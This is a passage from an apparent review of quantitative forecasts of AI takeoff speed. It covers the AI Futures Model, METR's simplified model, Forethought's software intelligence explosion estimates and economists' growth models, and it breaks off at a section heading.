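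The measurement is rough, since METR wouldn't be surprised by a total speed-up from 1.3 to 3. The measured value is still well below the range that determines the length of takeoff. Lifland and his colleagues estimate that AI makes overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. If half of ordinary progress comes from software, that corresponds to a software multiplier of about 2.4, roughly half the value at which the takeoff forecast begins.

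## The AI Futures Model: research taste, compute growth and training time

Kokotajlo and Lifland's AI 2027 forecast used a guessed progress multiplier for each milestone and held hardware fixed. The AI Futures Model, which replaced it, calculates the multiplier continuously from coding labour, experiment compute and research taste, and lets the company keep adding chips. One simulation runs from the present day to superintelligence, so many of the assumptions that determine when takeoff starts also affect how long it lasts.

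AI Futures Project divides the simulation into three stages, although the same equations apply throughout. In the first, AI takes over coding until it qualifies as an Automated Coder. In the second, its research taste catches up with the best human researcher's, which makes it a superhuman AI researcher. In the third, people can no longer contribute to AI research, and AI keeps improving until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

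### From coding to research effort

The original version estimates when the Automated Coder will arrive by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon, which is how long people need for the longest coding tasks an AI can usually complete. The forecaster has to guess what time horizon an Automated Coder would need. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median guess was one year of human work, and Lifland's was 125 years. In a comment on the AI Futures Project blog, Lifland calculated that switching from Kokotajlo's guess to his own moves the milestone from October 2028 to December 2029. The delay is only 14 months because later doublings of the time horizon take less time in the model.

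The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve as effective compute grows. By default the curve levels off at 105%, so it passes 100% at some finite level of compute. If it levelled off at exactly 100%, people would always have some coding left to do.

Until AI can do every coding task, the tasks it can't do limit the gains from automating the others. The model uses the same kind of formula as Davidson's but sets ρ to −2 instead of −0.5, so one task can less easily substitute for another. Automating half of all coding tasks can multiply coding labour by at most 2.8, compared with 8 under Davidson's value.

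Extra coding labour and extra compute both bring diminishing returns. A hundred times as much coding labour counts as only ten times as much, because coders working in parallel duplicate and delay one another's work. Ten times the experiment compute counts as about 4.5 times as much. With L and C standing for labour and compute after these reductions, the number of useful experiments a company can run, its experiment throughput X, is

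X = [w C^ρ + (1−w) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here w is the weight on compute, and ρ is about −0.155. A negative ρ means that even unlimited coding labour can't produce unlimited experiments, because the supply of chips is limited. Where this limit lies is very uncertain. The model's 90% range for the research speedup from unlimited coding labour is 2 to about 200 times.

Research taste T then multiplies throughput to give research effort, which drives software efficiency S through Jones's law:

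dS/dt = T X S^(1−β)

Better software raises effective compute, which increases both the share of coding that AI can do and the quality of its taste.

### How the model measures taste

A researcher with median taste scores 1, and one at the 99.9th percentile scores 3.7, so the second researcher makes 3.7 times as much progress with the same experimental capacity. The model assumes that taste is lognormally distributed among researchers, so each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by about 1.5.

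AI's position on this scale, in standard deviations, rises steadily with the logarithm of effective compute, at a rate Lifland and his colleagues call the taste slope. A superintelligent AI researcher, roughly 9.3 standard deviations above the median, would choose experiments about 50 times as well as a median researcher. The model caps taste, but the cap has little effect around the human range.

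There is only slight evidence that each standard deviation of research taste is worth the same amount. In a survey with twelve responses, the gain per standard deviation was about the same near the top of the human range as over the whole upper half. No one can check this at nine standard deviations, where it matters most for how quickly AI gets from the best human level to superintelligence.

In the model, a company's research taste is the average over everyone who chooses experiments, and AI replaces each person it surpasses. At first it replaces only the weakest researchers, so the average barely moves. Once it has surpassed nearly everyone, the company's taste rises as fast as the AI's. An average may understate the influence of the best researchers, who also set directions for their colleagues. If they direct most of a company's work, AI with middling taste would add less than the model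 predicts, and more of the gain would come late.

### When taste alone is enough

After AI has taken over research, more coding adds less and less, because experiment compute is scarce. Whether progress can still accelerate on fixed hardware then depends on taste. Suppose that each doubling of effective compute gives m doublings of taste. With compute and throughput constant, T rises as S^m, so

dS/dt ∝ S^(1+m−β)

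This is the research law from the earlier discussion of AI researchers, with m replacing λα. If m exceeds β, taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, and each doubling takes less time than the last. AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

In this model's feedback loop, an AI company that already has plenty of labour keeps speeding up by getting more from each experiment, whereas in Davidson's work better software mainly adds to the number of AI researchers. Getting more from each experiment partly answers the objection that limited compute would stop an intelligence explosion, but only if research taste can keep rising far beyond the human range.

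With Lifland's median inputs in December 2025, m was 0.248 and β was 0.315, so there was no singularity. Each doubling of software would take about 5% longer than the one before, and each doubling of the progress multiplier would take 20% longer. But the inputs are uncertain, and m exceeded β in 38% of his simulations.

### The December 2025 results

With Lifland's parameters, getting from an Automated Coder to ASI took less than a year in 26% of simulations and less than three years in 43%. The median was about five years. Some simulations went from a superhuman AI researcher to ASI within months. In others, the intelligence explosion fizzled out, and AI reached superintelligence only after the company acquired more compute.

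Lifland then raised the two probabilities to 30% and 60%, which brought his own median down to about two years. The chance of a takeoff lasting between one and three years rose from 17% to 30%, while the chance of one lasting under a year rose by only four percentage points.

One reason for the adjustment was that the model leaves out AI's ability to speed up chip design, chip production and the wider economy. These take longer to respond than software, but Lifland thought a year might be enough for them to make a substantial difference. They matter most when there is no taste-only singularity and the company needs more hardware to reach ASI. He also expected companies with abundant AI labour to switch to research that needs less compute. He thought mistakes in the model were more likely to make it too fast than too slow, but he gave this less weight than the other considerations.

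Kokotajlo made a similar adjustment, giving a median of about a year and a half. He trusts the model less on how long takeoff will last than on when it will start. In December, he expected arguments about how to model takeoff to matter more than new evidence about particular inputs. For instance, the model treats compute as the main bottleneck on research, but he wanted to look further at delays from steps that must happen in sequence.

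In the simulations, runs that reach automated coding early tend to have fast takeoffs, partly because the model links progress in coding to progress in research taste. Kokotajlo questioned this pattern and suggested that a late start could instead produce an extremely fast takeoff. Companies would have accumulated far more chips by then, and if the first AI able to automate research used compute wastefully, it could quickly find large savings.

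### Why the forecast became slower and less divided

A fair comparison of the two forecasts starts both at the superhuman coder, the earlier forecast's first milestone. The new model gives a 38% chance that getting from there to ASI takes no longer than the earlier forecast's median, down from 50%.

The main reason is a lower estimate of how quickly AI's taste improves. The AI 2027 forecast based its estimate of how sharply progress would accelerate on a guess about how long people would need to turn a superhuman coder into a superhuman researcher. For the new model, AI Futures Project instead used data on how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various other measures. Those data concern other skills, and taste could improve more slowly because researchers may wait months to learn whether an experiment was worth running.

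The newer distribution is also less divided between very fast and very slow takeoffs. The AI 2027 forecast assumed no hardware growth, so a run in which software progress slowed could last for decades. In the new model, compute keeps growing during such a run. AI Futures Project thinks this is the main reason for the change, but has investigated it only briefly.

With Lifland's median values, compute growth can sustain software progress without a singularity. Suppose AI does all the research, experiment throughput stays constant and training compute doubles every year. The extra compute adds 0.248 doublings of taste a year, while each doubling of software lowers software's growth rate by a net 0.067 doublings (β minus m). The two effects balance when software doubles about 3.7 times a year (0.248/0.067), and progress speeds up or slows down toward that pace.

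Without growth in compute, software progress would keep slowing indefinitely. The steady pace is sensitive, though, because it depends on a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If m were 0.2 instead of 0.248, the pace would fall to 1.7 doublings a year.

The model's developers think it probably still gives too much weight to takeoffs longer than ten years because its supply of compute follows a preset path. AI that designed better chips or built factories faster would make those takeoffs shorter.

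### The slope that divides the forecasters

The taste slope affects the length of takeoff far more than any other input. In spring 2026, Kokotajlo's median estimate of the slope was 3.0 and Lifland's was 2.1. With Kokotajlo's median inputs, getting from an Automated Coder to ASI took one year in the model. Lifland reported on the AI Futures Project blog that changing only the slope to his own value increased this to 1.75 years.

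Other inputs can stretch takeoff beyond six and a half years. They include how far AI must advance beyond a superhuman AI researcher to reach TED-AI (AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks), how fast software was improving in 2024, and how much research slows when a company has a tenth as much compute for experiments.

In August 2026, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* added a third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, and revised some of these estimates. An unpublished evaluation by P-Zero Research had suggested that AI's taste was improving faster than Lifland thought. In its preliminary results, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste on tasks with checkable answers. Lifland raised his slope to 2.3 and his estimate of the ratio between the best and median researchers' taste from 3.7 to 4. Kokotajlo did not change his slope because it was already higher.

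The table compares the three forecasters' median inputs in August. The third column is Lifland's December value of m, scaled in proportion to the slope and to the logarithm of the ratio, as the model's lognormal rule implies.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Best-to-median taste ratio | Approximate m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Halstead | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | About 4 | 0.38 |

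If β is still 0.315, Halstead's and Kokotajlo's medians imply a taste-only singularity, and Lifland's falls just short. A modest difference in the slope therefore determines whether research accelerates without more hardware. The evidence from P-Zero Research bears directly on this disagreement, but results on checkable tasks may overstate AI's research taste. Choosing a research direction that takes a year to produce results is a harder test of taste than picking the better of two experiments that someone has already run.

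### Adding training time

In the December version, better software raised the capability of the leading AI immediately. In practice, a new training method makes a company's AI smarter only after the company trains a model with it. The August revision therefore simulates the training run of the leading model, which makes takeoff somewhat slower and very fast takeoffs less likely.

Training time matters most when progress is fastest. If a company discovers in a week what used to take a year, but needs three months to train a system that uses the discovery, the better AI can't help with research until that training ends. Meanwhile, the existing AI can keep finding improvements for the next training run, so the delay doesn't stop progress.

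AI Futures Project had previously implied that its forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the forecasters had assumed there would be none. All its forecasts now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. The durations therefore exclude any delay that governments or companies might cause by regulating AI or pausing its development.

Lifland and Kokotajlo continued to shorten the model's takeoffs by judgement. Halstead instead wrote simple rules for the time from an Automated Coder to TED-AI. In each simulation, he capped this time at two, five or ten years or left it uncapped, with equal probability, to allow for AI-designed hardware. He also gave each simulation a 25% chance of a six-month minimum, to allow for bottlenecks that nobody has thought of. His example was retraining, which the model had left out until then.

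The caps halve the probability of a takeoff longer than five years, and the floor cuts the probability of one shorter than six months by a quarter. Halstead wrote that modelling hardware automation properly would make takeoffs of five years or more "quite unlikely", but the caps may be too weak to reflect that view. If half of the original simulations exceeded five years, a quarter still would after he applied the caps.

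The durations that the forecasters have given so far cover different versions and, in Halstead's case, a shorter stretch.

| Forecast | Stretch | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland's inputs, December 2025 | Automated Coder to ASI | Median of about 5 years; 26% under 1 year, 43% under 3 years |
| Lifland's own view, December 2025 | Automated Coder to ASI | Median of about 2 years; 30% under 1 year, 60% under 3 years |
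| Kokotajlo's own view, December 2025 | Automated Coder to ASI | Median of about 1.5 years |
| Kokotajlo's median inputs, spring 2026 | Automated Coder to ASI | 1 year |
| Halstead's own view, August 2026 | Automated Coder to TED-AI | Half of simulations capped at 5 years or less; a quarter last at least 6 months |

The three forecasters disagree more about the start of takeoff than about its length. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* gives their median dates for an Automated Coder as November 2027 (Kokotajlo), January 2029 (Halstead) and January 2030 (Lifland). The update combined time horizon with two other ways of estimating when the milestone will arrive, which gave similar dates.

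### The November 2026 update

Less than three months later, METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was already speeding up overall progress by a factor of 1.7. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, which produced the fastest predicted progress of the three, the August model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

Lifland and colleagues responded by keeping only the simulations that matched the new estimate. Among these, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. In the median simulation, AI's research taste reached that of a median researcher by September 2026, compared with about May 2030 under Kokotajlo's default settings from December 2025. Also requiring the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026 gives later dates, because it implies that the speed-up has been growing more slowly.

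Simpler extrapolations, most of which ignore any further acceleration from automation, put the superhuman AI researcher between July 2027 and mid-2028. The forecasters' overall probabilities that TED-AI would arrive before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. If a superhuman AI researcher comes first, and no earlier than January 2027, then TED-AI must follow within a year to arrive before 2028. The update is mainly about dates, but it therefore implies a substantial chance that the second half of takeoff will be very short.

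Selecting simulations in this way can also shorten the durations, because early progress and fast takeoff are correlated in the model. In December, 17% of all simulations accelerated at least as sharply as the AI 2027 forecast, compared with 35% of those with a superhuman coder in 2027. The new evidence concerns only early progress. The observed speed-up was also so improbable under the model that its equations may be wrong, and selecting the simulations that fit would not correct them. Lifland and his colleagues considered several explanations, including changes to the equations, but reached no firm conclusion.

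Tadepalli (2026), in *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects to how the model handles the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI. The model treats TED-AI as one more advance in AI research, so faster research brings it closer. People who expect a longer takeoff often think AI will need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect however good the researchers are. METR studied the automation of AI research at one company, so its findings provide little evidence about that obstacle. Tadepalli finds the obstacle plausible but doesn't claim to know how large it is. He also thinks extra compute for experiments probably contributed to Anthropic's acceleration. If so, some of the speed-up may have come from hardware that the company would have to keep buying.

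Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, accepts that research automation would quickly lead to broader superintelligence, but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. Without a deliberate slowdown, he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He disagrees with the update mainly about when takeoff will start, rather than its length, which is Tadepalli's main objection.

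### METR's model without research taste

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa built a version with eight for METR, partly because the larger model's dates were so sensitive to the time-horizon trend. Changing one input, which determines whether successive doublings of time horizon get easier, could move the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa's model doesn't use time horizon. Its equation for software is

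dS/dt = [L/(1−f)]^α C^ζ S^(1−β)

Here L is human labour, C is compute, and f is the share of AI research tasks that AI has automated. The factor 1/(1−f) comes from people concentrating on the remaining tasks, as in Davidson's model. The exponents α and ζ (zeta) give the returns to labour and compute. The automated share rises along an S-shaped curve:

f = 1 / [1 + (E/CS)^v]

E is the effective compute at which AI can do half the tasks, and v determines how quickly that share rises as effective compute grows. Under Kwa's range for v, going from 50% to 73% takes between 4.5 and 67 times as much effective compute. Going from 50% to 99% takes between about a thousand and 240 million times as much, and the share never reaches 100%.

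Kwa assumed that AI had automated 25% to 50% of research tasks by January 2026, and that software efficiency was then growing fivefold a year. The median simulation passes 99% automation in 2032. By 2035, research output in most simulations is 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, and software is 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient. The date of 99% automation depends most on how fast ideas get harder to find and how fast automation follows capability. The relative importance of labour and compute has little effect, because both are growing quickly.

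Kwa chose several conservative assumptions and spent only about 15 hours on the project. He thought the model probably could not be tested on earlier data, because AI had automated so little research before 2025. His 2032 date predates METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration, so it is better evidence about how the simplified model behaves than about the current pace of progress.

Kwa's simplified model omits the part of the AI Futures Model that describes takeoff. At 99% automation, each remaining task gets 100 times as much human labour, but with Kwa's range for α, research becomes only about 1.6 to 5 times as fast. AI that chose experiments 50 times as well as a person would not speed up research further, because the equation has no term for how well experiments are chosen. Growth can be faster than exponential only if labour or compute grows that fast. Kwa therefore gives no duration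 from automated research to superintelligence. He adds that if superhuman taste makes research orders of magnitude more efficient, takeoff could be faster than his equations predict.

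## Models of a software intelligence explosion

In the AI Futures Model, a company can keep adding chips during takeoff. Researchers at Forethought instead hold hardware fixed and ask how much AI could advance by improving its own software.

### Estimating the returns to research

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked only whether progress would accelerate once AI did all the AI research. Progress accelerates if r, the returns to software research, is above 1.

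Estimates of r compare growth in cumulative research with gains in efficiency. If cumulative research doubled three times while efficiency doubled six times, r would be 2. Cumulative research is measured in years of work, so 200 people working for a year add twice as much as 100. According to Forethought, the best data come from Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, which puts r at about 1.4. Training efficiency in that field doubled every nine months, which at that value of r implies that cumulative research doubled about once a year.

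Good data are scarce. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* describes frequent measurements of software progress as rare. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) used the number of published papers to represent research effort. Their central estimates of r ranged from 1.2 to 1.9 for computer vision, language models and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). The uncertainty was large, and the whole 90% range was above 1 only for language models.

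Counting papers in one field misses ideas borrowed from another, so Ho and Whitfill also tried data from OpenAI. Each year, the company's compute spending had grown about 3.7-fold and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the training efficiency of language models had tripled. If compute gets two thirds of the weight, these figures imply an r of about 0.96. The figures leave out academic research, which probably grew more slowly, so the true value could be higher. It could also be lower, because some of the apparent software gains may have depended on bigger computers, as Chan and colleagues point out. Ho and Whitfill calculate that a fixed supply of experiment compute could cut all their estimates by two thirds, to below 1.

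An r only moderately above 1 can imply rapid change. Chan and colleagues averaged the results for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times as fast in about 17 months.

That calculation includes no ceiling, compute shortage or initial jump in speed. It also uses a λ above 1, so doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the pace of research. With the same r but Davidson and Houlden's λ of 0.6, the tenfold increase would take about three years.

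### Davidson and Houlden's four inputs

Davidson and Houlden followed in August 2025 with a simulation of how fast and how far software would improve. It begins when a company deploys ASARA, AI that fully automates AI research and supplies 900 times as much research labour as the company's human staff. The simulation assumes that nobody pauses the work to check its safety or legality.

| Input | Low | Median | High |
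|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up in software progress | 2 | 8 | 32 |
| Returns to software research (r) | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Distance to the limits of software | 6 OOMs | 11 OOMs | 16 OOMs |
| Returns to parallel labour (p, equal to λα) | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

Most of Davidson and Houlden's estimates of the initial speed-up were between 10 and 28, and several drew on the same surveys as the AI 2027 forecast. A simple economic calculation gave 15. In that calculation, 30 times as many researchers would make progress 2.8 times as fast, since they would duplicate some work, and having each think 30 times as fast would multiply that by 5.5. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median because earlier AI would already have found the easiest improvements. Their simulation doesn't distinguish faster researchers from extra ones, and its equation gives a speed-up of 900^0.3, or 7.7, which is close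 to the median they chose.

For r, they began with the computer vision estimate and adjusted it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes AI more capable, which is worth more than extra copies | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| The supply of compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
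| Researchers no longer get bigger computers, on which new kinds of algorithm start to work | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The final figure is close to the first only because adjustments that nearly tripled r offset others that cut it by more than two thirds. The increase for capability is especially uncertain. Davidson later calculated that, under his assumptions, ten times the effective training compute would make research four times as fast. When he combined the AI 2027 survey with an estimate by Greenblatt, he got only 2.2 times, and he concluded that he might have given capability too much weight. Davidson and Houlden put r between 1 and 2 when counting only improvements that reduce the compute needed to run AI.

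The input p measures how much extra parallel labour speeds up progress. If p is 0.3, doubling the number of AI researchers makes progress about 23% faster. According to the paper, no good evidence is known for the value of λ, one of the two components of p.

Davidson and Houlden started their estimate of the limits of software with human learning. A brain performing 10^15 FLOP a second would do about 10^24 FLOP over 30 years. If training ASARA took 10^28 FLOP, AI could become four orders of magnitude more efficient before it learned as efficiently as a person. They widened this to a range of two to six orders of magnitude, then estimated how far AI could improve on human learning.

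| Source of improvement over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Learning from more data | 10 to 100,000 times |
| Spending more time on relevant material | 3 to 10 times |
| Learning from better data | 3 to 300 times |
| Avoiding the brain's physical constraints | 3 to 100 times |
| Combining the strengths of different people's brains | 3 to 10 times |
| Using a better learning algorithm | 3 to 30 times |
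| Communicating better than people can | 3 to 10 times |

The largest gain comes from applying a rule for language models to the brain. The rule calls for about 20 pieces of data per adjustable connection, but a brain has around 10^14 connections and takes in only perhaps 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years. Multiplying all the gains gives 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. The paper lowers the upper end to 10 because 14 seemed extremely high and some of the gains might overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders of magnitude needed to match human learning gives the range of 6 to 16.

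### One run with median inputs

The simulation repeats three steps:

1. Double the level of software and add the time this took to the clock.
2. Multiply the length of the next doubling by 2^(p(1/r−1)).
3. Lower r by a fixed amount, chosen so that it reaches zero at the ceiling.

Software has recently doubled every three months on the authors' scale, so with a speed-up of eight the first doubling takes about 11 days. Davidson and Houlden treat 11 OOMs as 11 years of recent AI progress, with four doublings of effective compute a year, or 44 in all. Each of these is worth two doublings on their software scale, which puts the ceiling about 88 software doublings away. (A ceiling of 44 software doublings would leave no room for the ten years of progress that some of their runs contain.)

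At each doubling, r falls by 1.2/88, or about 0.014. The second doubling takes 97% as long as the first, and the run continues as follows.

| Software doublings completed | r | Length of the next doubling | Time since ASARA | Years of AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 11 days | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 1.00 | 9 days | 4.7 months | 1.9 |
| 24 | 0.87 | 10 days | 7.3 months | 3.0 |
| 35 | 0.72 | 17 days | 11.7 months | 4.4 |
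| 49 | 0.53 | 94 days | 29 months | 6.1 |

Progress is fastest at the sixteenth doubling, reaching nearly 11 times its recent pace. That is only a third faster than when the company first deployed ASARA, so most of the speed comes from the initial speed-up. In the first year, software improves as much as it would in about 4.4 years at the recent pace. Its doubling time is back to three months after about two and a half years. Doubling the initial speed-up would make everything in this run happen twice as fast.

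### Years of progress

A year of total progress includes gains from both compute and software, and Davidson and Houlden assume that each recently contributed half. If compute is fixed, software has to supply all the progress, so three years of total progress requires six years' worth of software progress, or 24 doublings. If software had instead contributed two thirds, the same 24 doublings would equal four years of total progress.

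The simulation was run many times, each time with values for the four inputs drawn at random from their ranges, to count how often a given amount of progress occurred within a short period.

| Amount of AI progress | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | 57% | 41% |
| At least 10 years | 18% | 12% |

They round these to about 60%, 40%, 20% and 10%. For comparison, OpenAI took three years to get from GPT-2 to ChatGPT, and another three to reach its reasoning model o3. Davidson and Houlden think 30 years of progress in one year would require a radically new kind of AI, because software would otherwise have to improve by 30 orders of magnitude.

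The one-year results depend heavily on the range chosen for the initial speed-up. Fitting three years of total progress into one year requires software to improve six times as fast as usual, on average, and the initial speed-up is at least six in about 60% of draws. Fitting in ten years of progress requires software to improve 20 times as fast, and the initial speed-up is at least 20 in 17% of draws. Both percentages are very close to the published results. Progress may speed up or slow down a lot in individual runs, but over a year these effects roughly cancel out across all the runs.

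Acceleration matters more for the four-month results. Ten years of progress in four months requires an average speed-up of 60, almost twice the highest initial value, so every run that achieves this must accelerate considerably after ASARA arrives.

Automation would make AI progress faster even if r were below 1. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* estimates the size of this speed-up if there is no software intelligence explosion and compute keeps growing at a constant rate. Part of the speed-up comes from AI researchers increasing in number and quality faster than human researchers do.

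### Retraining and a gradual start

One variant of the simulation accounts for the time it takes to train new models from scratch. Whenever software progress becomes twice as fast, training runs must become half as long to keep up, so the company uses one doubling of software to shorten training instead of making AI more capable. This weakens any acceleration, but it also softens any slowdown, because training runs can lengthen again. The results barely change, with a 57% chance of three years of progress within one year and a 19% chance of ten.

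This variant sets no minimum training time, although Ord expects such a minimum to end the acceleration early. A minimum would affect the four-month results most, because a company that still needed three months to train a new model could finish only one training run in four months.

In the other variant, AI's help with research grows gradually over five years instead of all at once. The chance of at least three years of progress within one year is 59%, and the chance of at least ten years rises to 32%. Davidson and Houlden attribute the increase to more favourable inputs. The simulation starts earlier, when more easy ideas remain, so they raised the median r from 1.2 to 1.7 and the median distance to the ceiling from 11 OOMs to 14. Davidson has said that with the original inputs a gradual start would slow the explosion, since AI would use up many easy improvements before it fully automated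 research.

### How much of the ceiling is guesswork

Critics have objected most to the estimated limits of software. One asked why better data could make learning at most 300 times more efficient, rather than 3,000 or three million times. This critic also worried that equations and thousands of simulations would make the forecast look better supported than it is.

Davidson largely accepted the point about the ceiling. Some of the ranges came from asking relevant experts to guess, and the figure for better learning algorithms was meant to cover any improvements that the other categories missed. He agreed that the true uncertainty was much wider than the simulation's range but argued that the estimates were still somewhat informative. Ten OOMs would be far more than any measured improvement in training efficiency, and returns could easily fall below 1 before software had improved that much.

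He also reran the simulation with the upper limit on improvements over human learning raised from 10 OOMs to 16. The chance of three years of progress within a year hardly changed. The chance of ten years rose by about ten percentage points, and the chance of more than 15 years within four months rose from almost zero to about 10%. The guesswork about this limit therefore matters most for the most extreme outcomes. A much lower ceiling would also affect the central ones, because r would fall faster. With the ceiling at 44 software doublings, the run with median inputs would produce about three years of progress in its first year instead of 4.4.

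Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation. They assume that progress follows smooth trends, so they probably underestimate the chances of a sudden breakthrough and of an early dead end. They also assume that extra effective compute will keep improving AI as much as it has recently, which may be too optimistic if AI companies have to spend a lot of compute producing new training data. Davidson considers the treatment of data one of the model's biggest weaknesses, since AI has already been trained on most of the internet and would have to generate much of its future training data. Holding compute fixed, however, makes the results more conservative.

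### Better chips and more chips

If software progress slows, AI might still speed up its own development by designing better chips or building more of them. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) compares these feedback loops with the one in software.

| Feedback loop | Work that AI takes over | Main delays | Chance that the loop accelerates by itself | Room to increase effective compute |
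|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Research at AI companies | About three months to train a new model | 50% | 12 OOMs |
| Chip technology | Research at chip companies and their suppliers | Months to upgrade factories, and many more to make the chips | 65% | 6 OOMs |
| Chip production | Building and running chip factories, including mining the materials | Years to build a factory | 80% | 5 OOMs, or 14 using all the sun's energy |

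The slower loops are more likely to accelerate. Historically, each doubling of hardware research inputs has produced about five doublings in operations per dollar. The return on researchers' labour alone would be lower, but probably still more than one doubling per doubling of labour. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and better designs for them would make growth faster still. Scarce raw materials could slow growth, but new technology has usually more than made up for such shortages.

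Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research first and chip production last. They estimate a 75% chance that the feedback loops in software and chip technology together would produce accelerating progress, and a 90% chance if the chip production loop is included. These estimates do not account for regulation or conflict.

In the most gradual scenario, improvements in software and chip design aren't enough to accelerate progress, which continues at roughly its early-2020s pace until AI and robots have expanded chip production. Progress then speeds up until effective compute doubles every few months or less. In another scenario, a rapid software explosion slows after about three orders of magnitude of improvement, and chip production is then slow to start expanding. In both scenarios, AI becomes significantly superhuman only after long delays and a lot of industrial growth.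 In the fastest scenario, software improves by six orders of magnitude or more within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in making chips before software progress slows.

Davidson and colleagues think effective compute might eventually double every day, about 100 times as fast as it does now. Developers could test some software improvements within a day, and fruit fly populations can double their total brainpower in days. But a fly's brain can't run arbitrary programs, so flies are weak evidence about how quickly robots could make computer chips.

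The run with median inputs falls between the two scenarios that begin with a software explosion. Software progress takes about two and a half years to return to its recent pace. That leaves enough time for chips designed by ASARA to reach data centres, and perhaps for the first new factories to open.

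## Economists' growth models: how fast output grows after automation

Building more chip factories and robots takes resources from the rest of the economy. Growth models describe that economy and calculate how fast output rises as machines take over work. They can therefore estimate how long it takes to get from a given level of automation to a growth rate, such as 30% a year, or to a singularity (the date on which the equations make output infinite), but not to superintelligence.

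### Steady, rising and infinite growth

Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat AI as the latest stage in about 200 years of automation. In their equations, producing goods and new ideas involves many tasks, some of which machines can do. They work out how output changes over time depending on which tasks machines take over, but they give no dates.

| What machines take over | What stays fixed | What happens to output |
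|---|---|---|
| A constant fraction of the remaining production tasks each year | Number of workers and other technology | Grows at a steady rate in the long run |
| A constant fraction of the remaining research tasks each year | Number of researchers | Grows at a steady rate, faster than without automation |
| All production tasks | Pace of technological progress | Growth rate rises forever, but output is finite at every date |
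| All research tasks | Number of workers producing goods | Becomes infinite in finite time, unless ideas get harder to find too quickly |

In the first two cases, automation is never complete. If machines take over 2% of the remaining tasks every year, people still do 13% of the original tasks after a century. In the chapter's simulation of automated production, workers continue to earn about two thirds of all income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and relatively expensive.

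Once machines do all production, output depends only on capital and technology, and its growth rate is

g + sA − δ

Here g is the rate of technological progress, s is the share of output invested, A is the yearly output from each unit of capital, and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose each dollar of capital produces 40 cents of output a year, the economy invests 20% of its output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If technology improves by 2% a year, growth starts at 5% a year and takes about 70 years to reach 30%. If technology improves by 10% a year, growth starts at 13% and reaches 30% in about 11 years. Explosive growth could therefore come long after machines can produce everything.

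When machines do all the research instead, the stock of ideas A follows

dA/dt = K A^(1−β)

where K is capital and β is the fishing-out exponent from the research law. Capital grows roughly in line with ideas, so the right-hand side rises roughly as A^(2−β). That is enough for infinite output in finite time only if β is below 1. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, take a value of 3 for the whole economy from earlier research. At that value, growth would slow down even with every research task automated.

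In a literature review, Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production would dramatically raise growth under a wide range of assumptions, but that automating research alone might not.

Growth can also explode before automation is complete if tasks can replace one another more easily. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. When it is 1, instead of below 1 as in the cases above, machines can do a fraction x of production and y of research, and output becomes infinite in finite time if

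y / [β(1 − x)] > 1

This version assumes that output rises in proportion to ideas. If x and y are equal and β is 3, machines must do more than three quarters of each kind of work. Philip Trammell later found an error in the chapter's proof of this result and supplied a correct one.

One example in the chapter describes superintelligence as self-improving productivity at cognitive tasks that eventually becomes infinite. The example gives no dates and doesn't define when ordinary AI becomes superintelligence. Output also becomes infinite if the AI can keep speeding up innovation in physical work. But if physical tasks are essential and natural laws limit their productivity, intelligence could grow without limit while output did not. For instance, computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War, while power plants have improved only modestly and face thermodynamic limits.

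### Workers that the economy can build

AI can add to the workforce as well as improve technology. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, give three arguments for explosive growth from AI that can flexibly replace human labour. One is that any number of workers can use the same idea, so doubling workers and machines doubles output even without new ideas, and more than doubles it once the extra researchers make discoveries. Extra output pays for more AI workers, which produce still more, as in GATE after full automation.

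If AI does all production and research, a constant share of AI workers does research, and β is 3, each doubling of output eventually takes about 13% less time than the one before. Annual growth then takes about 33 years to rise from 10% to 30%, and output becomes infinite about 17 years later. So the equations can produce a singularity even when ideas quickly become harder to find, but it may take decades.

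Erdil and Besiroglu give this argument weight because the same kind of model explains reasonably well both the slow growth before industrialisation and the steady growth of recent times. They acknowledge that good evidence for choosing between growth theories is hard to get. Growth can exceed 30% a year without improvements in general technology, as it does in GATE, but in that case it won't necessarily keep accelerating.

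### Full automation in 5 or 20 years

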